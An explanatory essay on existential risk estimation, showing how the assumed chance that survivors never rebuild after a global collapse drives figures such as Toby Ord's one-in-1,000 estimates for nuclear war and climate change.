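# How the Assumed Probability of Non-Recovery Changes Estimates of Existential Risk

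## How a non-recovery assumption enters an existential risk figure

An existential risk estimate gives the probability that humanity will die out or permanently lose its long-term prospects within some period, usually the next hundred years. The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance at one in six for the coming century. Ord and others build such totals by combining separate estimates for hazards such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, artificial intelligence, asteroids and volcanoes.

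A few of the hazards on these lists would probably end humanity. Most would more likely kill a great many people and leave survivors who might or might not rebuild. To add such a hazard to the total, an estimator needs a probability that the survivors fail to recover. No one has ever observed a worldwide collapse, so there is almost no evidence for this number. Estimators still multiply the hazard's probability by it, so two people who agree on how likely a war is can differ a hundredfold on how much existential risk the war carries.

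### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the underlying distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger, because the second also prevents everything the remaining 1% and their descendants might have gone on to do. With today's population, that 1% is about 80 million people.

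Not everyone shares Parfit's view. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study of how the public judges human extinction, describes the opposing view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people now alive, so it is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly all of them.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the 80 million survivors recover. If they never do, the first war destroys almost as much of the future as the second. If they have an even chance of recovering, it destroys about half as much in expectation.

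A disaster on the scale of the first war is a global catastrophe, meaning worldwide harm that need not be permanent. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the term has no single precise definition, though estimators often use it for a disaster that kills more than 10% of people within five years. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says it happens when intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. Ord defines it more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction destroys potential too. Greaves's examples of existential catastrophe without extinction include a war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level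 and never regain advanced technology. Ord's book, *The precipice* (2020), calls this unrecoverable collapse and lists it beside extinction and permanent dystopia, which need not follow any mass death.

People often confuse existential risk with extinction risk. The Australian Treasury (2026) published a speech that gives Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction with no survivors. In the podcast interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord defines the figure more broadly, as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, whether because of extinction, irrevocable collapse or something similar. He also dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, not to the deaths, so a figure for this century can include a collapse whose survivors die out in 2600.

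### When a collapse counts as unrecoverable

After a global collapse, the survivors eventually either die out or rebuild. Ord counts the collapse as an existential catastrophe if they are more likely to die out than to rebuild.

Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that people without industry also lack the means to destroy themselves, so their risk of extinction should fall back to the natural background rate. Ord puts that rate below one in 2,000 per century because *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. He agreed that Koehler's point was roughly right, though it depends on how the collapse happened, since extreme warming might leave a more dangerous planet.

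If survivors die out at a steady rate x per century and rebuild at a steady rate r, the chance that extinction comes first is x / (x + r). With x at one in 2,000, extinction comes first about 0.5% of the time if the survivors have a 10% chance of rebuilding in any given century, and about 5% of the time if they have a 1% chance. For extinction to come first half the time, the chance of rebuilding must also fall to one in 2,000 per century, which means an average wait of 200,000 years. Steady rates are a simplification, and a few thousand hungry people in the first decades after a disaster surely face worse odds than an established species does. Still, anyone who assumes a high chance of non-recovery has to believe either that the survivors live in a much deadlier world than our ancestors did, or that something blocks rebuilding more or less permanently. Wiblin mentioned one possible obstacle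 to rebuilding, which is that we may have burned the fossil fuels a second industrial revolution would need.

The chance of rebuilding also depends on how much is lost and how much must be regained. Ord defines collapse as the loss of all civilization, a return to the condition of 15,000 years ago, and finds it encouraging that civilization has arisen independently more than five times. Wiblin replied that industry has arisen only once. A milder collapse, to a pre-industrial world, is easier to cause, and recovery would then depend on whether industry returns. Ord conceded that the milder collapse might be the more important one to study. He told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others put it at 10%.

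Read strictly, the word "likelier" makes Ord's test a yes-or-no rule with a 50% threshold. A collapse with a 60% chance of non-recovery counts in full, and one with a 40% chance counts for nothing. Greaves explores a definition that works in much the same way, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of the future. Greaves suggests 90% for that fraction and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. The alternative is to classify a collapse by whether humanity actually recovers. The collapse with a 60% chance of non-recovery is then probably an existential catastrophe, and an estimator enters it at 0.6. Numerical estimates need this second reading, because on the first one a small change of opinion near the threshold would add a whole hazard to the estimate or remove it.

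### The arithmetic

Take one hazard and one century. Let c, the catastrophe probability, be the chance that the hazard causes a global catastrophe in that time. Some share of those catastrophes, e, kills everyone or nearly everyone. The rest, 1 − e, leave survivors, and the survivors fail to regain an advanced civilization with probability n. The permanent share f, meaning the share of catastrophes that end in extinction or non-recovery, is then

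f = e + (1 − e) × n

and the hazard contributes c × f to existential risk. If a hazard has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, 2% of such catastrophes are extinctions and 10% of surviving populations never rebuild, then f is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.8%, and the contribution is 1.18%.

Most of that 11.8% came from n, as is usual for familiar hazards. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of extinction, though it takes the catastrophes themselves very seriously. When e is close to zero, f is roughly equal to n, the least-known number in the formula. For outcomes that are permanent by definition, such as a lasting AI takeover, n drops out and f is 1.

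Contributions from several hazards do not quite add, because a future that one hazard has already ruined cannot be ruined again. Humanity has to survive every hazard on the list, so the survival chances multiply. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses this rule for any number of statistically independent threats. In the notation above:

total = 1 − (1 − c₁f₁) × (1 − c₂f₂) × … × (1 − cₖfₖ)

Multiplying survival chances instead of adding risks makes a large difference when the risks are very high. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths describe two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% increases the overall chance of survival more than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6% and 4% of 80% is 3.2%. The difference shrinks as the risks get smaller. For example, two risks of 10% each combine to 19%, while their sum is 20%. Elga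 accepts that the difference is modest above a 90% chance of survival. A plain sum is a decent approximation for most published estimates.

The formula assumes for simplicity that the hazards are independent, but one could cause another. A pandemic could set off a war, for example. If the hazards tend to occur in the same futures, the true total is somewhat lower than the formula gives. Whatever the connections between them, the total cannot exceed the sum of their contributions.

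### A blight and a comet

In an invented case, a crop blight has a 20% chance this century of starving more than a tenth of the world. It almost never kills everyone, so e is 0.1%. A giant comet has a 1% chance of striking, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers round, and 90% of strikes would kill everyone. The same n applies to the survivors of either catastrophe.

| Non-recovery probability n | Blight's contribution | Comet's contribution | Total |
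|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.90% | 0.94% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.90% | 1.12% |
| 5% | 1.02% | 0.91% | 1.91% |
| 10% | 2.02% | 0.91% | 2.91% |
| 50% | 10.01% | 0.95% | 10.86% |

The comet goes from being more than twenty times as important as the blight at the top of the table to less than a tenth as important at the bottom, with no new evidence about either. The break-even value of n for this pair is about 4.4%, and both 1% and 10% are ordinary assumptions about recovery.

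The total changes less evenly. Raising n tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, increases it by less than a fifth, because most of the risk comes from the comet, whose contribution barely depends on n. Raising n from 1% to 50% multiplies the total almost tenfold. If a third hazard adds a flat 10% and allows no recovery, raising n from 0.1% to 1% still makes the blight more than five times as important, but it moves the new total only from 10.8% to 11.0%. A reader who saw only the total might conclude that recovery is a side issue.

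The reason is that when f rises for one hazard, the total rises by that increase times the hazard's c, times the chance of surviving all the other hazards. When the other risks are small, that chance is close to 1, so the effect on the total is roughly proportional to c. Raising f by ten percentage points adds about two points to the total for the blight and about a tenth of a point for the comet. The gap is wider for n, which applies only to catastrophes that leave survivors and so matters most for common, survivable disasters. Its effect depends on c × (1 − e), which is 19.98% for the blight and 0.1% for the comet, a factor of 200.

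### Why the permanent share needs a threshold

The value of f depends partly on what the estimator counts as a catastrophe, because f is a ratio and that definition affects its denominator. The examples so far have treated f as a property of the hazard alone.

The value of f for war depends on how many people a war must kill to be counted. The two world wars each killed many millions, and the world rebuilt within a generation. If every war that kills a million people counts, the share from which humanity never recovers must be tiny, because nearly all such wars leave most of the planet intact. If only wars that kill billions count, the share is larger, perhaps much larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance this century of a war that kills at least a million people is 30%, with a 6% chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 1.5% chance of one that kills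 at least half. Suppose also that the chance of a war from which humanity never recovers is 0.06%, and that all such wars are in the deadliest group. Then f is 0.2% for wars that kill at least a million people, 1% for those that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and 4% for those that kill at least half. All three values of f are consistent with the same beliefs, and each gives 0.06% when multiplied by its own c.

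The estimate can be wrong when the two numbers come from different sources. An estimator who takes the 30% from a historian of war and the 4% from a specialist in civilizational collapse gets 1.2%, which is twenty times too high. Combining 1.5% with 0.2% gives an answer twenty times too low. Both errors are hard to spot because each number is reasonable on its own.

The evidence also gets weaker as the threshold rises. Ord's preferred reassuring example is the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people without causing even a regional collapse of civilization. This is evidence against a high n for disasters of about that severity, at least where neighbouring regions keep functioning. It is much weaker evidence about a worldwide loss of half the population, and almost no evidence about Parfit's 99%.

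## Toby Ord's nuclear war estimate

Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000. Talking to Wiblin and colleagues in 2020, he broke this into a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century (c in the notation of the last section) and a 2% chance that such a war would be "the end of human potential" (f). Ord had expected a higher figure before he did the research for his book.

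The 5% is a judgement about geopolitics, and it covers only a very large war, such as one between the United States and Russia, not a single bomb or a war between two smaller nuclear powers. The 2% should therefore be combined with this 5%, not with an estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon goes off somewhere. Spread evenly over the century, 5% is about one chance in 2,000 each year, which may look low given the history of near misses. On a podcast about *The Precipice*, Ord described a Soviet submarine captain who ordered a nuclear torpedo fired during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and overruled him. Every result below is proportional to the 5%, so doubling it doubles them.

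### Where the 2% comes from

The main known way for a nuclear war to threaten everyone is nuclear winter. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, where it can stay for a decade or more. The ground cools, the time between frosts becomes too short for crops to grow properly, and people starve even in countries that were never bombed. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues introduced the hypothesis in 1983, and according to The New York Review of Books, the consequences they feared included human extinction.

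Ord finds nuclear winter plausible and very severe, but doubts that it could kill everyone. The opinion of the scientists who now work on the subject swayed him more than any particular finding. They do not suggest that it could cause extinction, and when asked, they say they don't really see how it would. Ord gives their doubts a lot of weight because he would expect anyone who studies nuclear winter for a living to lean towards the alarming end. This is a good argument about extinction but a much weaker one about recovery, because a climate scientist who doubts that famine would kill everyone has not said whether the survivors would rebuild.

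Ord also finds reassurance in geography. New Zealand and southeast Australia have long coasts and could do a lot of fishing, and New Zealand is not much of a target. It might not be able to get new microprocessors from China, but Ord finds it hard to see how its industrial society would fail. The case of southeast Australia is less clear. Ord recalls that the declassified Russian satellite photographs that appeared online covered Melbourne but not Sydney, which was still a target.

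Known mechanisms and current arsenals would therefore put f close to zero. Ord reaches 2% by making two allowances, one of which is for larger arsenals. Fallout was the main fear for much of the Cold War, until scientists realised that even that period's warheads could not have produced enough of it to threaten extinction. But a century leaves time for another arms race, and Ord can imagine one that ends with ten or a hundred times as many weapons. A country that expects to lose 99% of its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to build a hundred times as many.

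The larger allowance is for effects that nobody has modelled. Nobody suggested nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age. Scientists got there partly by studying other planets, including the dust storms on Mars, and Ord thinks they could easily have missed it, since the Cold War ended soon afterwards. There may be other such effects that nobody has discovered. On the podcast about *The precipice*, Ord said that the change to the world would be so rapid and severe that it is hard to be more than 99% confident humanity would make it through. Taken literally, this means f is at least 1%, and Ord's estimate is 2%.

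The 38 years before nuclear winter was noticed show that a very important effect can go undetected for a long time, but not how often such an effect would be severe enough to cause extinction. Nuclear winter, the only example available, apparently isn't. In 2020, 37 years later, it was still the main known way that nuclear war might cause extinction. Ord points out, however, that uncertainty mostly raises the estimated risk here. If scientists knew exactly how many people a nuclear winter would kill, they would know that it was not an extinction risk, so the worry comes from their not knowing.

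In the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in 2024, a reader named Vasco estimated that the yearly chance of extinction through nuclear war is roughly a million times lower than Ord's figure implies. Vasco allowed for unknown effects by assuming a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world could not grow enough food. Another commenter replied that such a low number requires enormous confidence, and that giving almost any weight to a more pessimistic model would raise it a great deal. Vasco answered that a model's predictions affect how much weight it deserves, and that the death tolls of past wars suggest extinction is very unlikely to begin with. A third commenter doubted that a few hundred years of data on war deaths could show how likely the most extreme death tolls are, because different curves fit the same data but give very different probabilities for them.

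The sceptic of statistical modelling seems right on that last point, since no past war involved arsenals like today's. But the whole exchange is about e, the share of wars that kill everyone. If Vasco is right that e is effectively zero, then f equals n, and the 2% could still be too low.

### Two outcomes in one number

Ord does not divide the 2% between extinction and collapse without recovery. In the interview, Koehler described the 2% as the chance that people "actually go extinct", and Ord agreed, although he had just called it the end of human potential, a phrase that in *The precipice* also covers unrecoverable collapse. Other accounts omit the distinction. *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, Lacey's write-up of a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the one in 1,000 as the chance that war and the famine after it end humanity.

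When Wiblin asked about recovery, he said his impression was that most people think survivors in New Zealand, Chile or Argentina would very likely rebuild. Ord answered that opinion is much more divided than that, and gave the 99.9% and the 10% mentioned earlier. He said that people disagree very widely on the subject, that there is very little information about it, and that he was no expert. In his book, Ord makes no claim about whether unrecoverable collapse is likely. He treats it as a serious possibility without relying on it entirely, and he thinks that whether it adds more risk than extinction depends on the hazard.

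These opinions don't give f directly, because they are about what happens after civilization has collapsed, and a full-scale war might not collapse it everywhere. If New Zealand keeps its power stations and universities, for example, the 99.9% and 10% figures don't apply. So n for nuclear war is the chance that the war brings civilization down worldwide, multiplied by the chance that nobody then rebuilds it.

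If full-scale nuclear war never causes extinction, Ord's 2% must come entirely from collapses that survivors fail to recover from. Someone who thinks survivors of a worldwide collapse would fail to rebuild 90% of the time needs only a 2.2% chance that the war causes such a collapse. Someone who puts failure at 10% needs a 20% chance of collapse. Someone who is 99.9% sure of recovery cannot reach 2% this way, since even a certain collapse would give only 0.1%. That person can accept Ord's number only by believing that about 1.9% of full-scale wars would kill everyone, which the nuclear winter researchers doubt.

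People with opposite views about recovery can therefore agree on 2%, but they would disagree about what to do. Research into the effects of nuclear war is very valuable if the risk is mostly extinction through some unknown effect, while stores of seeds and technical manuals look better if the risk is mostly a failure to rebuild.

Andy Weber, who has worked in the Pentagon, is among the more pessimistic about the effects of nuclear war itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of excerpts from its podcast interviews, he says he has no doubt that a large enough nuclear war would bring on a nuclear winter, and calls it a "near species-ending event". Even on his account some people would survive, and humanity's recovery would depend on what they managed to do.

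### Changing the 2%

With the chance of war fixed at 5%, the nuclear figure is simply 5% of f.

| Permanent share f | Existential risk from nuclear war this century | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2% (Ord) | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1 in 40 |
| 90% | 4.5% | 1 in 22 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 900. They correspond to the two extreme opinions that Ord reported, if every full-scale war collapses civilization worldwide. That assumption is hard to defend, so the bottom row is better treated as an upper limit than as a view anyone is likely to hold. Even on the most pessimistic view of recovery, an f of 50% requires that a war bring down every industrial society, including New Zealand's, more than half the time. An f of 10% requires only an 11% chance of worldwide collapse on the same view, or a 20% chance if civilization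 has a 50% chance of recovering.

At the other end, f can plausibly fall below 0.1%. A reader who is 99.9% sure of recovery and also thinks worldwide collapse unlikely will get a figure well below one in 20,000.

Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by the researcher MichaelA, quotes the caption to the book's table of risks, where Ord says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If all of that error were in f, f could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 6%. MichaelA found a factor of 3 surprisingly narrow and thought uncertainty about the order of magnitude would be more appropriate. A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 comes from rounding, since Ord seems to round many of his figures to the nearest power of ten, and a number more than about three times too high or too low would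 have rounded to a different power.

For nuclear war, MichaelA's doubt looks justified. The opinions on recovery that Ord describes range from 0.1% to 90%, and a modest change in the chance of collapse is enough to push f outside the band. But however pessimistic one is about survivors' prospects, nuclear war cannot contribute more existential risk than the 5% chance that it happens, which is half the risk Ord assigns to AI.

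### No civilization, or no industry

The chance of worldwide collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Ord uses a very demanding definition, the loss of all civilization, and finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could cause that. He told Wiblin and colleagues that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has focused more in its writings on a fall to a pre-industrial world and the chance of rebuilding industry afterward.

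A pre-industrial collapse has to be at least as likely as the end of civilization, because a world that has lost farming and cities has also lost its factories. It is probably much more likely. A war would end civilization only if people everywhere, even far from any explosion, stopped farming, living in towns and keeping records for so long that the skills died out. Industry is more fragile because it needs fuel, spare parts, machine tools and specialists, and most countries import some of these. New Zealand could presumably run for years without new microprocessors, but it is less clear that it could run for sixty years without anything from abroad. Ord's argument is therefore much more reassuring about the end of civilization than about a pre-industrial collapse.

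But n also becomes harder to judge. Because civilization arose several times, Ord finds it hard to believe that survivors would have only a 10% chance of regaining it. Industrialization began only once, then spread so fast that nobody will ever know whether China or India would have industrialized on their own a few centuries later. This single case fits equally well with the idea that industrialization was inevitable and with the idea, which Wiblin mentioned, that it depended on particular features of technology and politics at the time. Whichever idea is true, people in an industrial society who wonder about its origins will always find at least one industrial revolution in their past.

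Ord told Koehler that the reasoning behind the natural extinction rate, which infers low risk from long survival, is much less reassuring about civilization. Cities and writing are only about 50 centuries old, and a record of that length is compatible with a risk of around 2% per century, which matches his 2% for nuclear war only by coincidence. Industrial society is about two centuries old, so its record is compatible with a risk of 50% per century.

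Invented numbers show how much the baseline can matter. Suppose that a full-scale war has a 1% chance of ending civilization everywhere, after which survivors fail to rebuild 30% of the time. That adds 0.3% to f. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of a milder collapse, to a pre-industrial world, from which survivors fail to recover 5% of the time. That adds another 1%. Counting only the deeper collapse gives a nuclear risk of about one in 6,700, and counting both gives about one in 1,500. If the 5% failure rate is really 20%, the combined risk becomes one in 465, and if it is 0.5%, one in 5,000. At 5%, the milder collapse accounts for most of the risk, and that failure rate is the number with the weakest evidence. A reader of Ord's 2024 talk made a similar complaint. The reader did not challenge the extinction estimates, but thought that nuclear war posed a far greater risk than the other hazards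 of a return to the Middle Ages with no clear way back.

Unlike people in 1500, though, survivors of a nuclear war would have libraries, scrap steel, modern crop varieties and the knowledge that an industrial world is possible. In the collection from 80,000 Hours, Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about restarting civilization, gives the example of germ theory. Someone who knows that invisible living things cause disease, and who can make glass and shape it into a lens, can skip centuries of wrong guesses. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from several kinds of disaster, finds that a small population would not be the obstacle for long. If 90% of people died and the rest multiplied at about 1% a year, a rate she attributes to early farmers, the population would return to its present size in about 240 years. With 99.999% dead, it would take about 1,200 years.

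David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after a catastrophe, is also optimistic but lists several things that might go wrong, among them the shortage of fossil fuels that Wiblin raised. Something might wipe out the grasses, including wheat and maize, which fed most early civilizations. The trauma might favour nastier, less trusting people, so that strangers no longer cooperated. Or the disaster might permanently lower human intelligence, which would matter if our species was only just clever enough to build industry. Not all of these fit a nuclear war. The fuel problem applies after any collapse, but the loss of the grasses seems more likely to come from a plant disease.

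Nuclear winter would also be temporary. In Rodriguez's nuclear winter scenario, about 90% of people die, but the environmental damage clears up after five to ten years. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked Ord for an example of irrevocable collapse, he described a catastrophe that also ruins the environment, making rebuilding impossible. A few years of failed harvests would not do that. The short duration of the damage is probably the best argument for a low n after nuclear war in particular, but it is weaker against the pre-industrial baseline, where recovery may depend more on coal and luck than on climate.

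A rebuilt world might also be a bad one. Ord mentioned that some people think modern values are fragile and might not return along with industry, though he does not rely on the argument himself. This possibility would not show up in n, because the survivors do regain an advanced civilization. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* took a related view. They thought Ord's estimate of direct extinction was too high, but that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, through other dangers that a war would make worse or through terrible regimes that become permanent. Ord accounts for indirect risk with what he calls risk factors, which raise existential risk from other sources without being its direct cause. According to the summary by Wiblin and colleagues, he thinks that war between great powers effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential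 risk over the century. That is over ten times his direct figure for nuclear war, and changing f in the table does not affect it.

### What Ord has said since

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said nuclear risk was "up" but gave no new estimate. He gave three reasons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone expected when he was writing *The Precipice*. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to lapse in two years. And the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field.

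Ord explained that his published figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. The unrounded estimates could still have changed substantially. If the chance of war rose from 5% to 7.5% and f from 2% to 4%, the unrounded estimate would triple to 0.3% and still round to one in 1,000.

The talk is also more explicit than the interview about recovery. Ord said one reason he had not rated nuclear war higher was that, with existing arsenals, there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction, "nor a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". So both the extinction and non-recovery parts of the 2% are mainly allowances for uncertainty. The 2025 collection from 80,000 Hours includes the 2020 passage on recovery, with the same 99.9% and 90% figures.

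Ord thought in 2024 that stockpiles, which had been falling since 1986, would most likely start to rise, perhaps by a lot. New START expired in February 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, its chief American negotiator, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that the United States and Russia had no major constraints on each other's arsenals for the first time in about 50 years. An arms race affects both of Ord's numbers. It may make war more likely, and it makes the findings on fallout and famine behind the 2% less reassuring, because the scientists who doubt that a nuclear war could kill everyone have studied the arsenals that exist now.

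## Toby Ord's climate change estimate

Ord estimates that climate change has about a one in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. He calculates the nuclear figure by multiplying the chance of a nuclear war by the chance that it would permanently destroy that potential, but for climate change he gives only the final number. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knows of no mechanism by which warming could end humanity's prospects, and that his estimate comes mainly from not trusting the models enough to rule one out.

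### Looking for a mechanism

Ord began his research hoping to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus, in which the oceans evaporate, the water vapour traps more heat, and temperatures rise by hundreds of degrees. A paper in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide could do this on Earth unless the sun grew brighter. A milder version, the moist greenhouse, might add about 40°C, and some models do not rule it out. Ord expects neither, but he could not dismiss them as firmly as he had hoped.

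Ord also found the Earth's past less reassuring than he had hoped. The planet has been much hotter than it is now without the oceans boiling away, but in some of those periods the land formed a single supercontinent. The present rate of warming may be unprecedented too, but nobody can tell because measurements from the distant past are thousands of years apart.

Ord also looked at permafrost and methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the ocean floor. Each holds more carbon than humanity has emitted so far. Scientists expect any release to take centuries, but they can't put a firm limit on it. The clathrates hold roughly 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon, and attempts to model burning that much fossil fuel give 9 to 13°C of warming. Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, thinks fossil fuels alone are less likely to cause that much warming, because people could only ever extract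 between 1,000 and 3,000 gigatonnes. Burning all the extractable carbon would most likely produce 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C.

At about 10°C of warming, parts of the world become too hot for people to survive outdoors, but coasts suffer much less and high plateaus such as Tibet stay tolerable. Ord looked at models of warming up to about 20°C and still found substantial habitable areas. He accepts that this would be a terrible disaster, but says that if astronomers found a planet with a third of the Earth's land, nobody would conclude that it could never support a civilization.

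The remaining possibility is a mechanism that nobody has thought of, as nobody had thought of nuclear winter for most of the Cold War. Ord thinks humanity would look foolish explaining to Saint Peter that it had changed the climate more than at any time in millions of years, but that its scientists had checked several pathways and none of them led to disaster.

The lack of a known mechanism is more reassuring the harder people have looked for one. Ord's critics give him some support on this point. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors who responded expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. Yet fewer than 10% of the temperature rises mentioned in the panel's reports are that high. Researchers have given the least attention to the outcomes that matter most for existential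 risk.

Still, a doubt of this kind would fit a risk of one in 10,000 as well as one in 1,000. Kemp calls Ord's use of a precise figure "largely baseless". That seems a little harsh for a number that Ord rounded to the nearest factor of ten, but Ord gives no reason to choose the higher figure over the lower one.

### Splitting the figure

Ord came closest to stating a permanent share when he told the Los Angeles Review of Books that we can't be more than "maybe 99 percent sure" of surviving a very severe warming event. If that means an f of 1%, his one in 1,000 estimate implies a 10% chance of such an event. Ord did not draw this conclusion himself or say how much warming counts as very severe.

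A 5% chance of extreme warming gives the same total if f is 2%, the share Ord uses for nuclear war, and a 1% chance does if f is 10%. All three chances of extreme warming are illustrations, not Ord's estimates. The table applies a range of values of f to each.

| Permanent share f | 1% chance of extreme warming | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
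| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 |

Each of the three probabilities has some support, but for different amounts of warming. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, whom Kemp cites, put the chance of passing 6°C at about 10% if carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million. Halstead gives the present level as 415. He puts the chance of 4°C under current policy at around 5%, and the chance of 6°C well below 1%.

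If the middle column means 4°C, an f of 2% is therefore a much bolder claim there than it would be for 10°C. Halstead cites models in which 4°C does damage equivalent to about 5% of world output and people on average still eat more than they do today. These models leave out tipping points and war, so they could be badly wrong. But anyone who reaches one in 1,000 through 4°C of warming has to believe that 2% of such worlds never recover.

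As with wars, f depends on which events count. Warming could pass 4°C without killing a tenth of the world's people. If only one case in five kills that many, the 5% chance of extreme warming becomes a 1% chance of global catastrophe, and f has to be 10% instead of 2% to give the same total.

Halstead's own estimate falls near the top of the table. He built several models of the direct risk of extinction from climate change and struggled to get it above one in 100,000 over all time. If the chance of 6°C is 1%, that gives an f of 0.1%. This covers only extinction, but Halstead also thinks there is minimal risk of climate change destroying world agriculture through the collapse of ecosystems.

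### Why recovery might be harder, or easier

The bottom row is difficult to defend. It implies that extreme warming would end humanity's prospects half the time, although Ord can't name a mechanism by which it would do so even once. Still, non-recovery may well be more likely after a climate collapse than after a nuclear war, because the damage lasts longer. Soot from burning cities would clear within about a decade, but according to Halstead, carbon dioxide takes hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless someone removes it. Survivors without industry could not remove it, so they would have to rebuild in the climate that caused the collapse.

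Survivors might also have less fuel to rebuild with. If the warming came from burning nearly all the accessible coal and oil, little would be left for a second industrial revolution. If it came instead from the climate being more sensitive to emissions than expected, much of that fuel would still be in the ground.

The main reason for optimism is that warming takes decades, so farmers can change crops and people can move. Wiblin pointed out that food output has so far kept rising as the planet heats. Even an enormous death toll might also leave many survivors. A commenter on *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* cites an estimate by Richards and colleagues (2023) that about 6 billion people would starve to death by 2100 if warming reaches 8 to 12°C or more. The commenter thinks this is far too high because the calculation holds cropland area constant.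 Even if it is right, at least 2 billion people would be left, about as many as were alive in the 1920s.

### A smaller world

Wiblin raised a case between permanent catastrophe and full recovery, in which warming makes 80% of the habitable land unusable and the rest can never feed more than a billion people. That might be too few people to fill the specialised jobs an advanced economy needs. With too few researchers, and too few factories to make things like microprocessors, technology might stall for good even though civilization survived.

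Ord thought this was possible but not very likely. The world had about a billion people around 1800, when industrialization was already under way, so a billion should be enough to get that far. The survivors would also have a great deal of time and would know how today's technologies work. He accepted that the argument must hold for some population size, since ten people would never reach space however long they had. He also stressed that only a very extreme event could remove more than half of Earth's habitable area.

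Koehler replied that even if a smaller world got well past the technology of 1800, it might be less likely to ever settle beyond Earth. Ord wasn't sure that the chance would fall by much. But he said that if the smaller world halved humanity's potential, it would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe, and this "would change things a bit in the analysis".

Counting worlds that survive in a reduced state could change the estimate a lot. With a 5% chance of extreme warming and an f of 2%, the total is 0.1%. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of the cases that are not permanent catastrophes leave a smaller world with half its potential, the loss per case of extreme warming is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 11.8%, and the total rises to 0.59%. If only a tenth of those cases leave a smaller world, and it loses just 5% of its potential, the total is 0.12%. Ord's estimate of one in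 1,000 therefore depends on his doubt that the loss would be large, and it leaves little room for such worlds.

Counting the loss of half the future's value as half an existential catastrophe also departs from the definition of an existential catastrophe as the loss of most of that value. Under that definition, a world that keeps half its potential might not count as an existential catastrophe at all.

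### Climate change as a risk factor

Climate change could also add to existential risk indirectly, as a risk factor. Ord measures a risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were absent from the coming century. He thinks that eliminating any chance of war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the risk. His total is one in six, so a tenth is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. Nations that trusted one another more would build fewer weapons and cooperate better on everything else.

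The results for different risk factors do not have to add up to the total. Great power war and climate change might both raise the risk from engineered pandemics, for example, so eliminating either would remove some of the same risk. Ord likes the measure because it puts work on peace and work on asteroids on the same scale. But he worries that it could become an excuse for people to go on doing whatever they were already doing, since almost anything they care about, such as better education, probably affects existential risk a little.

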